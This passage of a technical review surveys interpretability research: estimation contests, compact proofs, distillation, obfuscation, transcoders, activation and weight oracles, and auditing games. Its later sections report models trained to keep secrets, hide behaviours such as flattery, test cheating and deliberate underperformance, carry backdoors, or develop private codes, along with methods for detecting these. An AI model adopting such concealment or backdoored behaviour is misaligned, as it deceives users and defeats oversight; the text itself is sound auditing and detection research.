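Wu and colleagues conjecture that a "mechanistic" method can match or beat any estimation procedure if it receives the history of how the network's weights were chosen. A mechanistic method draws conclusions from the network's structure and never assumes that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose its only information about a network is that the average output should be about 0. It then tests 100 of the 2^n possible inputs, and all of them give 1. Its estimate of the average becomes 100/2^n, whereas a sampling method would estimate 1.

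An earlier version of the conjecture, the "matching sampling principle", appears in the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*. In this version, the estimator receives the weights and an "explanation" of the network that can't be much longer than the list of weights. The estimator must be as accurate as 1/ε² random runs and take no longer, up to a constant factor. Because an explanation could simply contain the answer, the estimator must accurately answer randomly chosen questions about the network.

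ARC supports the principle by arguing that when a simple prediction about a circuit is off by too much to be chance, something in the circuit must explain the gap. Suppose a simple analysis predicts that a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%. Sampling can detect the difference with about 10,000 runs. The explanation might be that the output depends on only ten of the bits. An estimator given this fact can find the exact figure by trying all 1,024 combinations of those bits.

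Structure can also make analysis much faster than sampling. If a failure requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance, its probability is 10^−18. Sampling would need about 10^18 runs to find it, but an estimator that treats the three conditions separately could measure the probability of each with about a million samples.

Finding such structure is much harder in a trained network. Cumulant propagation relies on each weighted sum having a nearly normal distribution, which training can prevent. If the neurons feeding into a sum all become copies of one another, the sum's distribution has the same lopsided shape as a single neuron's, however wide the layer is. Alignment Research Center doesn't expect the method to work even for a network with one hidden layer in which training changes only the output weights. In that case, the high-order cumulants that the method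 drops may be the largest.

The weights might also hide the structure. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* explains that most cryptographers believe a program can be rewritten so that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code beyond its inputs and outputs. ARC's answer is to watch training and record structure as it forms. Under one version of the conjecture, a program could do this with about as much computation as the training itself.

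This part of the conjecture has little evidence so far. According to the same post, ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type. ARC also admits that "mechanistic" has no clear definition, which makes the conjecture difficult to refute.

### A public test on deeper networks

In 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd began a contest to estimate the average activations of random ReLU networks. Entrants receive the weights and may use any method, including sampling. Phase 2 runs until 17 October 2026.

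| Test | Width | Hidden layers | Depth divided by width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment by Wu and colleagues | 256 | 4 | 1/64 |
| Contest, Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 |
| Contest, Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 |

According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. The organisers made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower to make cumulant propagation more competitive. If the conjectured (L/n)^K formula is right, this should help a lot, because it restores the L/n ratio from the original experiment.

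*A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a participant's summary of the published entries, reports that the gain from third-order cumulant propagation fell from a factor of 46 at depth 4 to a factor of 1.3 at depth 32. The participant relied partly on a language model to summarise the entries, and the leading teams had published nothing, so the census may miss the best methods.

Several published entries used analysis to improve sampling. One team used a quick analytic pass to sort neurons into those that are almost always off, almost always on or uncertain, then used samples mainly for the uncertain ones. Its entry had the lowest raw error of the published entries. Another team compared the sampled activations at layer 6 with an analytic estimate of their mean and used the difference to correct the final average. This correction improved the result by a factor of about 2.4 on networks the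 team hadn't used for tuning.

The contest doesn't test the conjecture about training history, because all its networks are random. Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes estimation for trained networks as challenging "even for tiny models".

### Proofs of accuracy

Cumulant propagation gives an estimate with no guarantee for the particular network. A proof can give that guarantee but may take far more computation. With 100 input bits, the most direct way to prove that a network computes the switch rule is to run it on all of the roughly 10^30 inputs. Knowing the mechanism allows a much shorter proof. If the weights on the 97 idle bits are exactly 0, we only need to check those weights and run the network on the eight combinations of x1, x2 and x3.

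Gross and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using small transformers with one layer of attention and no MLPs, trained to output the largest number in a list. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how a program called a verifier uses the weights and an explanation of how the network works to calculate an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. A wrong explanation can't produce a false guarantee, but it can make the guaranteed accuracy too low to be useful.

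A shorter proof generally gives a looser lower bound on the network's accuracy. Suppose a network applies two 1,000 × 1,000 weight matrices in a row. Multiplying them takes a billion multiplications and gives their exact combined effect. A shorter calculation adds up the absolute values in each row of both matrices, about two million numbers, and multiplies the largest total from one by the largest from the other. The result is a valid upper limit on the combined effect, but it is usually far too high because it ignores cancellation between positive and negative terms. At the extreme, a proof that involves no computation can guarantee only that accuracy is at least 0%.

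A good explanation improves this trade-off by showing which calculations the proof can safely skip. Gross and colleagues found that understanding the network better led to more efficient proofs, and that the tightness of the bound could measure how faithful an explanation was to the network's mechanism. But they could do little to shorten the part of the proof about how the network turns the numbers it attends to into an output.

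The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call "compounding structureless errors", small effects that the explanation doesn't cover. If ten such effects each change the output by 0.1 in effectively random directions, their combined effect is typically about 0.3, but a proof that doesn't track the directions has to allow for 1.0. They suggest replacing these worst-case limits with estimates of typical behaviour, which would make the proofs more like cumulant propagation, but the bounds would no longer be certain.

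## When does seeing inside a network bring no gain?

Reading a network's internals can save computation, but it can't reduce the amount of data that distillation needs if computing time is unlimited. In the statistical part of PAC-distillation theory, Boix-Adserà sets no time limit and treats the source model only as a function from inputs to outputs. The two-neuron and four-neuron networks for the switch rule compute the same function, so distilling either one requires the same number of samples, even though a linear probe can read x1 only from the four-neuron network.

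### How much data does distillation need?

Perfect distillation is possible if some algorithm can meet the PAC-distillation requirement for every ε and δ above 0. When perfect distillation is possible and the number of possible inputs is finite, it needs no samples. If there are N equally likely inputs, each mistake adds 1/N to the error, so a target model with an error below 1/(2N) makes no mistakes. The target class must therefore contain an exact copy of every source function, and an algorithm with unlimited time can find that copy without knowing the distribution D.

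In the running example, such an algorithm could compare every seven-node tree with the network on all 10^30 inputs. Boix-Adserà's method for extracting trees from activations draws samples from D only because checking every input would take too long.

Infinite input spaces can require some data. Suppose the inputs are whole numbers and the source outputs 0 for all of them. Each target has a cutoff i, and outputs 0 up to i and 1 above it. No target is exactly right, but an algorithm can draw n samples and set i to the largest number it sees. It fails only if numbers above i have a total probability of more than ε, and the chance that all n samples miss them is at most (1 − ε)^n. This is no more than δ when

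n = log(1/δ)/ε

rounded up, where log is the natural logarithm. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, 300 samples are enough.

The same argument works for any input space whose members can be put in a numbered list. The algorithm finds the sample furthest down the list and returns a target that matches the source on every input up to that point. The bound doesn't depend on the size of the source or target class. By contrast, the number of examples needed for learning grows with the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Distillation needs less data because the algorithm can get the source's output on any input, from either the weights or queries.

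Distillation can need much more data when no target matches the source and the goal is to find the best one available. Boix-Adserà gives an example with 2m inputs arranged in m pairs. The source always outputs 0, and each target outputs 1 on exactly one input from every pair. Every target makes m mistakes, so the best one makes them on the rarer input of each pair. To find it, an algorithm has to learn from samples which input is rarer in each pair, and this can take m/(20,000ε²) samples. At ε = 0.01, a million pairs can require 500,000 samples. The network's internals don't help, because they don't show how often each input occurs under the distribution D.

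Other cases are easier because the algorithm can ignore any target that makes all of another target's mistakes and more. The number of samples it needs then grows at most with the VC dimension of the remaining patterns of mistakes. But this dimension doesn't determine how many samples are necessary, since Boix-Adserà also gives a case where it is infinite and the algorithm needs no samples.

No similar dimension can settle the question in general. Fan Chen and Sasha Rakhlin pointed out to Boix-Adserà that finding the best available target is equivalent to a learning problem that Ben-David and colleagues studied in 2017. For some infinite input spaces, the standard axioms of set theory can neither prove nor disprove that a finite number of samples is enough to solve that problem. A quantity like the VC dimension, whose lower bounds can be checked using finitely many inputs and functions, would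 give a definite answer in these cases. This difficulty doesn't arise for networks on 100 bits, because a finite number of samples is always enough for a finite input space.

### Can a network hide how it works?

Access to a network's internals might also fail to save computation. One possible reason is obfuscation, which rewrites a program to hide how it works without changing its outputs. If obfuscation were ideal, no efficient algorithm could learn more from the code than from queries. *Endogenous Interpretation* (2026) notes that Barak and colleagues proved this ideal impossible in general, because for some functions, every program that computes them reveals a fact that queries don't.

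A simplified example is a program that stores a password and a secret, and returns the secret when given the password. It also accepts other programs as input and reports whether they would return the same secret for that password. Anyone with the code can give the program a copy of itself and get the answer "yes", but someone limited to queries has no such program to submit.

A weaker kind, indistinguishability obfuscation, does seem possible for Boolean circuits, which are built from AND, OR and NOT gates. If two circuits of the same size always give the same outputs, no polynomial-time algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart. Cryptographers constructed an efficient method in 2021, based on well-studied assumptions about which problems are hard (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024, *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*).

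Suppose two circuits compute the same function, one in clear steps and the other in a tangled way. After both are obfuscated, no efficient algorithm can tell which original each came from, so it can't recover the clear steps from one but not the other.

The same is true of neural networks. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) shows how to turn any Boolean circuit into an equivalent ReLU network in polynomial time. For example, ReLU(1 − x) computes NOT, and neuron A in the switch network already computes an AND. Anyone with the obfuscated circuit can convert it this way, so they gain no information from the network's weights, activations and gradients that they couldn't get from the circuit. Therefore, if the cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient algorithm can recover hidden structure from every network.

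Obfuscation doesn't protect a function that queries can identify, because it leaves the outputs unchanged. An algorithm could still use binary search to find the three relevant bits of an obfuscated switch network.

Training doesn't run an obfuscator, and Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce a network of this kind. They find it much more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in an informal sense. In Boix-Adserà's experiment, however, linear probes recovered nearly all the trees the networks had learned, so the intermediate steps in those networks weren't hidden.

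### Telling two nearly identical functions apart

Christiano and colleagues use obfuscation to prove a limit on detecting backdoors, which are hidden changes that make a model behave differently on a particular input. They define the task as a game:

1. An attacker chooses a distribution over inputs and a function f from a given class.
2. An input x* is drawn at random from the distribution.
3. The attacker chooses another function f* from the class. It must differ from f on x*, but on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
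4. A defender receives either f and a new random input, or f* and x*, with equal probability, and has to decide which.

The defender gets a complete description of the function. Guessing succeeds half the time.

With unlimited time, the defender's best chance of success is the larger of 1/2 and 1 minus a quantity proportional to ε times the VC dimension of the function class. The defender learns an approximation to the function from random examples and checks whether the two agree on the suspicious input. Repeating this and taking a majority vote makes the result more reliable. If an efficient algorithm can learn the class, this defence is efficient.

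For general circuits of polynomial size, Christiano and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time defender can do noticeably better than guessing. The proof assumes that indistinguishability obfuscation exists, and that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. The result holds even if f and f* differ on only one of the 2^n possible inputs. A defender with unlimited time would almost always win even then, because the VC dimension grows only polynomially with n while ε shrinks exponentially. The circuit's description therefore contains enough information to win, but no efficient algorithm can extract it.

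Decision trees are far easier to defend when inputs are uniformly random. The defender only has to follow the given input down the tree and reject it if it reaches a very deep leaf.

For example, suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and ε is 2^−40. A leaf at depth 20 receives one in 2^20 random inputs, so at most about 0.1% of inputs reach a leaf at depth 20 or more. Suppose f and f* give different outputs on x*, which reaches depth j in f and depth k in f*. They also differ on every input that matches x* on the bits tested along both paths. These inputs make up at least 2^−(j+k) of all inputs, so j + k must be at least 40. Since j is almost always below 20, k is almost always above 20. A defender who rejects any input that reaches depth 20 or more is therefore wrong at most about 0.1% of the time.

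This takes no longer than evaluating the tree once and requires no other inputs. Christiano and colleagues note that a slower defence could efficiently learn the function from queries, so the tree's structure mainly saves time here. They leave open whether an efficient defence exists for circuits of logarithmic depth.

### Questions that stay hard even with all the weights

Even without obfuscation, some simple questions about a network are hard to answer from its weights. Barceló and colleagues compare how much computation it takes to answer four questions about decision trees, perceptrons (which threshold a single weighted sum) and ReLU networks. They treat a class of models as more interpretable if answering these questions about it takes less computation.

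| Question | Decision tree | Perceptron | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change to this input that changes the output? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Do these input bits alone guarantee the output? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of bits that guarantees the output? | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
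| With some bits fixed, how many inputs give output 1? | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Every entry except "polynomial time" means that no polynomial-time algorithm exists under standard assumptions. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are thought to be harder than NP-complete ones, and #P is the class of solution-counting problems.

The first question is easy to answer for the switch tree. On the input (1, 1, 1), the tree tests x1, then x2, and outputs 1. To find the smallest change that gives 0, we start at the leaves and work upwards:

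- At the node that tests x2, flipping x2 leads to a 0, so the cost is 1.
- At the node that tests x3, flipping x3 leads to a 0, so the cost is also 1.
- At the root, keeping x1 costs 1 in total. Flipping x1 leads to the x3 node, so that route costs 2.

The answer is one flip, of x2. A tree with 1,000 leaves has 1,999 nodes, and the algorithm visits each of them once.

For ReLU networks, Barceló and colleagues prove hardness using the vertex cover problem (touching every edge with the fewest vertices), as Koch and colleagues did for learning trees. The following network shows the connection. It has one input bit per vertex and one hidden neuron for each edge between vertices u and v:

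ReLU(1 − u − v)

This neuron's activation is 1 if both bits are 0, and 0 otherwise. The network outputs 1 if all hidden activations are 0. When every input bit is 0, the output is 0, and the smallest number of input bit flips that changes the output is the size of the smallest vertex cover.

The weights list every edge of the graph, but finding the smallest vertex cover is still hard. Queries would reveal the edges too. If the input bits for u and v are 0 and all the others are 1, the output is 0 exactly when an edge joins u and v. For a graph with 100 vertices, reading the weights saves only the 4,950 queries needed to check every pair.

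Finding the smallest change can be harder for deeper networks. Barceló and colleagues show that it is harder with 36 layers than with six, if the weights have limited precision and a standard type of assumption about complexity classes holds.

Some questions are hard to answer even for decision trees, such as finding the smallest set of input bits that guarantees the output. For the switch tree on (1, 1, 1), x2 = 1 and x3 = 1 guarantee the output whatever x1 is, but no path in the tree tests only those two bits. In a large tree, the smallest such set may combine information from many paths, which helps to explain why finding it is NP-complete. Finding it is easy for perceptrons, but counting inputs is hard for them and easy for trees, so which of the two is more interpretable by this measure depends on the question.

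### Finding the neurons that matter

Researchers who study a network's internals often look for a circuit, a small set of neurons that reproduces some behaviour on its own. In the four-neuron switch network, A and B form a circuit because C and D have no effect on the output. A network of 1,000 neurons has 2^1000 possible sets of neurons.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, prove that many versions of this search are NP-hard or harder, even with full access to the network. Using a shallow network doesn't generally remove the difficulty, and many of the problems are also hard to solve approximately. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* gives a stronger result for networks with feedback loops, where simulating the network is already hard.

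Some less ambitious searches are feasible. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) compares several meanings of "minimal" on a small example. The example's output is the XOR of six components: x2, x1, x1, x1 XOR x2, x1 XOR x2, and 0. The duplicates cancel, so the output is x2.

| Type of circuit | Requirement, besides giving the right output | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of its components breaks it | The first five components |
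| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | x2, x1, x1 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | x1, x1 XOR x2 |
| Smallest | No working circuit has fewer components | x2 |

A quasi-minimal circuit is quick to find because the full network works and an empty one doesn't. If an algorithm removes neurons in a fixed order, the circuit must stop working at some step, and binary search can find such a step in about 20 checks for a million neurons. The resulting circuit may still contain many unnecessary neurons, but finding a locally minimal one can take on the order of a trillion checks.

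In practice, researchers use approximate methods. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes one that works backwards through the network and removes each connection that barely affects the output. This is slow for deep networks. A faster method, edge attribution patching, ranks all the connections by their estimated importance.

Adolfi and colleagues suggest that computational hardness helps explain why such methods often disagree or find circuits that don't match the network's behaviour. Poorly designed methods could cause the same failures, so these experiments don't show that typical trained networks are as hard to analyse as the worst cases.

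### What worst-case hardness leaves open

These proofs rule out efficient algorithms that work for every network, but one may still work for networks with a suitable structure, such as the linear representation property. Barceló and colleagues list their focus on the worst case as a limitation and call for research into which properties make networks hard to interpret in practice.

Hadad and colleagues show that useful guarantees are possible for some real networks. To find circuits in image classifiers, they used a neural network verifier, which can prove that a circuit's output stays close to the full network's for every input in a region around an image, not just a sample. Circuits found by sampling could fail after even a tiny change to the input. But each proof may take a lot of computation, so a method that needs only a few checks can still be slow.

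Distillation can also make a hard question easier by turning the network into a different kind of model. Boix-Adserà proposes that one class of models is at least as interpretable as another if its models can be efficiently distilled into the other class. If a network satisfies the linear representation property for a shallow tree, an algorithm can extract the tree and then find the smallest change to an input in one pass.

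This answer is certain to be right for the network only if the tree matches the network exactly. A tree with 1% error could be wrong about the input we ask about, or about the changed input it suggests. Running the network on both inputs will show whether the suggested change works, but proving that no smaller change would work is still hard for ReLU networks in general.

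## Do internals help people understand large language models?

A small decision tree cannot replace a language model, because the model gives too many different answers. Suppose a model can add two ten-digit numbers. Changing any one digit changes the sum, so a tree that tests the digits has to test all 20 of them on every path, which takes 10^20 leaves. A tree that was right on only 90% of random pairs would still need about 9 × 10^19 leaves, because a leaf that skips a digit gives the same answer for inputs with at least ten different sums, and so is right at most a tenth of the time.

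Researchers therefore distil individual layers of a language model, or its behaviour on a single prompt.

### Turning a layer into features

Researchers usually distil a transformer's MLP layers. The neurons in these layers are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a weighted sum of learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. A transcoder also uses sparse features, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it can replace the MLP. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) tested transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The transcoders did at least as well as sparse autoencoders on sparsity, faithfulness and ease of interpretation.

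The earlier superposition example shows why sparsity matters. Two neurons have activations (1, 0) for feature 1, (0, 1) for feature 2 and (1, 1) for feature 3. A sparse autoencoder could separate all three:

feature 1 = ReLU(neuron 1 − neuron 2)

feature 2 = ReLU(neuron 2 − neuron 1)

feature 3 = ReLU(neuron 1 + neuron 2 − 1)

It could reproduce the activations just as well by copying the two neurons. But then two features would be active whenever feature 3 occurs, so a penalty on active features favours the three-feature version.

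Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, work from the AI company Anthropic, used a "cross-layer" transcoder. Each of its features reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x_ℓ is the vector of activations at layer ℓ, the features a_ℓ and the predicted MLP output ŷ_ℓ are

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ · x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_(1→ℓ) · a_1 + … + D_(ℓ→ℓ) · a_ℓ

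JumpReLU keeps numbers above a threshold and replaces the rest with 0. Training adjusts the matrices E and D to minimise

loss = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + λ · Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖d_(ℓ,i)‖ · a_(ℓ,i))

Here y_ℓ is the real MLP output, and d_(ℓ,i) contains all the weights through which feature i at layer ℓ affects the outputs. Tanh is 0 at 0 and levels off at 1, so the second sum roughly counts the active features. The constant λ sets the penalty for each active feature, and c sets how quickly tanh levels off.

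Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active. This can go wrong even in simple cases. Ameisen and colleagues at first labelled one feature as detecting sums that end in 5, when it actually detected the addition of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9.

### Following a prompt through the replacement model

A "replacement model" substitutes transcoder features for every MLP and keeps the original attention heads. Ameisen and colleagues built one for an 18-layer language model, with 10 million features, about 88 of them active per token. Its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts where the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so agreement on ordinary text may be higher. Errors build up because each layer receives slightly wrong results from the layers before it.

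To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues use a "local" replacement model, which adds each layer's missing output back in and keeps the attention patterns fixed, so its output on that prompt exactly equals the original's. The outputs would match even if the features were useless, because the added corrections could supply the whole answer. They therefore measure how much of the influence on the output they can trace back through features to the prompt. In one representative example, this was 61% with the cross-layer transcoder and 37% with a separate transcoder for each layer.

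In one of their examples, the prompt is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and the model completes the acronym with "DAG". The local replacement model does this in four steps:

1. The words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features for those words.
2. Attention heads carry this information to the end of the prompt, where it activates features for writing D, A and G in the right positions.
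3. The letter features activate a feature for writing "DAG".
4. This feature raises the score for "DAG", along with features for being inside an acronym that already has its N.

The word "National" has little effect in this account. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly influences which words the attention heads attend to, which their method doesn't explain. In other prompts, the method therefore misses the most interesting step. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the method shows that the model outputs "Sally" because the name appeared earlier, but not that the model found the name by looking for what followed "Aunt" the first time.

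The original model may not use the same steps, so Ameisen and colleagues tested this by switching off features in it. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. When they made the same change in the original and local replacement models, the effects were reasonably similar one layer later but diverged considerably over many layers.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They found that the model has features for being unable to answer, and that features for familiar names suppress them. This suggests a mechanism behind some invented answers, which researchers can test.

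*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement between a replacement model and an original with 0.6 billion parameters, but all its prompts were about how AI agents store and retrieve memories. This figure isn't comparable with the earlier 50%, because the 2025 test used varied text and excluded the easiest predictions.

### Are learned features better than neurons?

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 public transcoders and found that many of their features were near-copies of single neurons. In late layers, these near-copies accounted for more than half of all feature activations. They also tended to reappear when training started from different random weights, while the other features varied more.

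Shabalin and Piotrowski then built a replacement from the MLP's own neurons. They kept only the largest activations, about 50 per token, and applied one learned linear map to them. In the language model Gemma 3 4B, this replacement changed the next-token probabilities less than the transcoders did, although it reproduced the MLP outputs less accurately. So part of what a transcoder learns improves its reconstruction without affecting the model's predictions. Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoders clearly beat neurons, but they had used neurons without a learned linear map. Shabalin and Piotrowski's neurons also did badly without the map.

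Transcoders were better than neurons at isolating very specific concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected the phrase, then looked at the text that activated each most. The text contained the phrase 75.6% of the time for transcoder features and almost never for neurons. Yet the neurons scored 0.988 out of 1 as detectors, which again shows that a high probe score can be misleading when a concept is rare.

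Simple linear probes are also hard to beat when researchers already know what to look for. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that Kantamneni and colleagues found in 2025 that sparse autoencoders did no better than logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. When Shabalin and Piotrowski extended the comparison to eight transcoders, the neurons matched or beat all of them. Learned features are therefore more likely to be useful when researchers don't know in advance which concept matters.

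### Asking a second model about the activations

Interpreting features takes a lot of work, so some researchers train a second language model to do it. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned language models to answer questions about activations from another copy of the same model. The oracle receives a question with some placeholder tokens, such as "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, its own activation vector h changes to

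h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

where v is an activation vector from the model under study. The formula rescales v to the same length as h, so the oracle can read activations from different layers.

The training data contained about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about the instructions the other model had received, and others were yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets. In the rest, the oracle had to predict the text before or after the passage that produced the activations.

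Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models trained to keep secrets. In one test, each of 20 models gave hints about a secret word but never wrote it. The oracle found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used internals. When the secret was an encoded instruction in the prompt, the figures were 59% and 52%. The best method that only queried the model made it continue the user's message from an opening such as "The secret is". The oracle matched or beat that method on two of the three secret-keeping tasks.

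An oracle is itself a capable language model, so it could answer correctly by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activations and guessing as any reader of that text would. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about 100 invented people, then gave the oracle activations from a prompt containing only a person's name. When asked for details such as the person's favourite food, the oracles for three open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% before training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The oracles were therefore reading some real information from the activations, but the open models themselves answered correctly over 80% of the time when asked directly.

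Karvonen and colleagues also found that oracles often give an answer even when they have little evidence for it. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this problem by using better training questions and activations from several layers. Their changes raised the score on their own benchmark, where 0 is chance, from 0.244 to 0.435, but the oracles still frequently invented details.

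Repeating a question helps identify guesses. In a secret-word test, Bauer and colleagues asked the oracle each question ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the questions still had an answer. Out of 1,000 questions, the oracle would give about 183 correct answers instead of 466. Agreement also doesn't prove that an answer came from the activations, since a model can repeat the same wrong guess.

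Query-based methods are strong competitors here too. In one test, an oracle had to explain why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. It scored 1.26 out of 5 when given activations from only the last token and 2.10 when given those from the last 50 tokens, which was more than the same model scored by reading the full text. But Bauer and colleagues say that in many settings a person can learn as much by reading the model's written reasoning. Oracles trained further on narrow tasks also failed to beat simple linear probes.

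### Can reconstruction check an explanation?

A natural language autoencoder is designed to check its explanations without labelled answers. One model describes an activation vector in words, and another tries to rebuild the vector from the description. The closer the rebuilt vector is to the original, the higher the reward. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), both models first train on summaries that the language model Claude wrote of the text before each activation. This initial training discourages descriptions that only the second model could interpret.

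A good reconstruction doesn't show that a description is true. If the first model always wrote "Paris" for texts about Rome, the second could learn to read "Paris" as Rome, and the reconstruction would be perfect. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that pairs of models trained together consistently developed private codes like this in an artificial setting where the true answers were known.

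Descriptions can also identify an activation without explaining it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses a study by Chalnev in which descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes classified the same activations better.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether descriptions of a model's activations reveal the native language of an essay's writer. As a control, the paper also gives the original model the essay itself and asks it the same question in 32 different ways. If the model answers correctly, reading its activations wasn't necessary.

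### Reading the weights

An activation oracle can describe only what happens on the inputs someone has tried. *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) therefore trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to answer questions about a network from its weights, without running it. The language model received each row of a weight matrix as one input vector, with a label for the matrix it came from. The networks it was asked about were transformers with about 2,000 weights, not counting the vectors that represent the 1,000 possible tokens. Each network read four tokens and chose one of ten classes.

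Kabra and colleagues first tested whether the oracle could calculate a network's output from its weights. When it had to calculate a whole MLP block in one pass, its accuracy plateaued at 45%. A classifier that didn't use the MLP's weights did equally well, so the oracle had been relying on a shortcut. Accuracy rose to 99% on new networks when the oracle did only the matrix multiplications and ordinary code did the other steps.

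They then trained an oracle on about 4,400 networks, many with harmless faults such as dead neurons or added noise. It learned to answer 17 questions, including whether the attention weights were unusually large. They tested whether its answers could reveal a backdoor, although none of the training networks had one. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen network with a backdoor looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, where 0.5 is chance. It compares the oracle with a formula based on the attention weights.

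| Backdoor | Weight oracle | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered by the first token | 0.889 | 0.927 |
| Same, trained to look normal to the formula | 0.822 | 0.802 |
| Triggered by the last token | 0.744 | 0.516 |
| First token, with a much weaker effect on training | 0.774 | 0.445 |

The oracle performed much better than the formula on unfamiliar backdoors, but the formula performed better on the type it suited. In a separate test on first-token backdoors, the oracle scored 0.93. At a setting that caught 94% of backdoors, it also flagged 20% of clean networks. If one network in 100 had a backdoor, about 95% of the oracle's warnings at that setting would be false.

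Kabra and colleagues didn't compare the oracle with querying the network. Trying all 1,000 tokens in first position, each with 20 random continuations, takes 20,000 runs of a tiny network and would probably expose many first-token triggers. Reading weights would be more valuable for backdoors that no efficient input search can trigger, but the experiments didn't include any. The method also doesn't yet scale, because the oracle's input grows with the number of weights and becomes impractical beyond a few million.

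Neither kind of oracle has a guarantee like PAC-distillation's, and neither do natural language autoencoders or full replacement models. The evidence for all of them is experimental.

### Internal tools and questions on the same task

Auditing games are a more direct test of whether internals help people. Researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. In a 2025 game by Marks and colleagues, the model had learned to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams discovered this. One model and four teams are too few to show how much internal access contributed. *AuditBench* also mentions a game in which querying the models was not enough to identify those that deliberately did badly on tests.

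*AuditBench* makes the comparison at a larger scale by replacing the human teams with an AI agent. Its 56 models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B trained not to confess. Among them they have 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery and a preference for Russia's interests. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. In each investigation it could name ten possible behaviours, and it succeeded if any of them was right.

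| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and automated generation of user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and automated prefilling (supplying the start of the answer) | 51.6% |
| Chat and honesty steering (changing activations to encourage honesty) | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't need access to activations. In each, another language model writes many varied prompts and the agent sees all the results. Their advantage came from this automation, since the same techniques scored only about 35% when the agent had to write the prompts itself.

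Whether internal tools helped depended on how the models had learned their behaviour and how strongly they had been trained not to confess it. Among models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% under the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing, but lowered it by 3.5 percentage points under the stronger. Among models that had learned from example conversations, the tools made little difference under the weaker training and lowered the success rate by 3.8 points under the stronger.

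One hidden behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation. In one version of the model, the agent found it in 1 of 16 investigations using chat alone. It succeeded in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, because features about AI governance led it to ask about specific laws. It succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle, but in 15 with automated prefilling and 15 with text completion, neither of which uses internals.

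The results also depend on how well the agent uses its tools. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Despite this strong clue, the agent usually kept asking general questions about code and missed the cheating. A more capable investigator might gain more from the same features. *AuditBench* may also make internal tools look better than they would on other models. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning can leave unusually readable traces in a model's activations.

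## What does interpretability lose in exchange for tractability?

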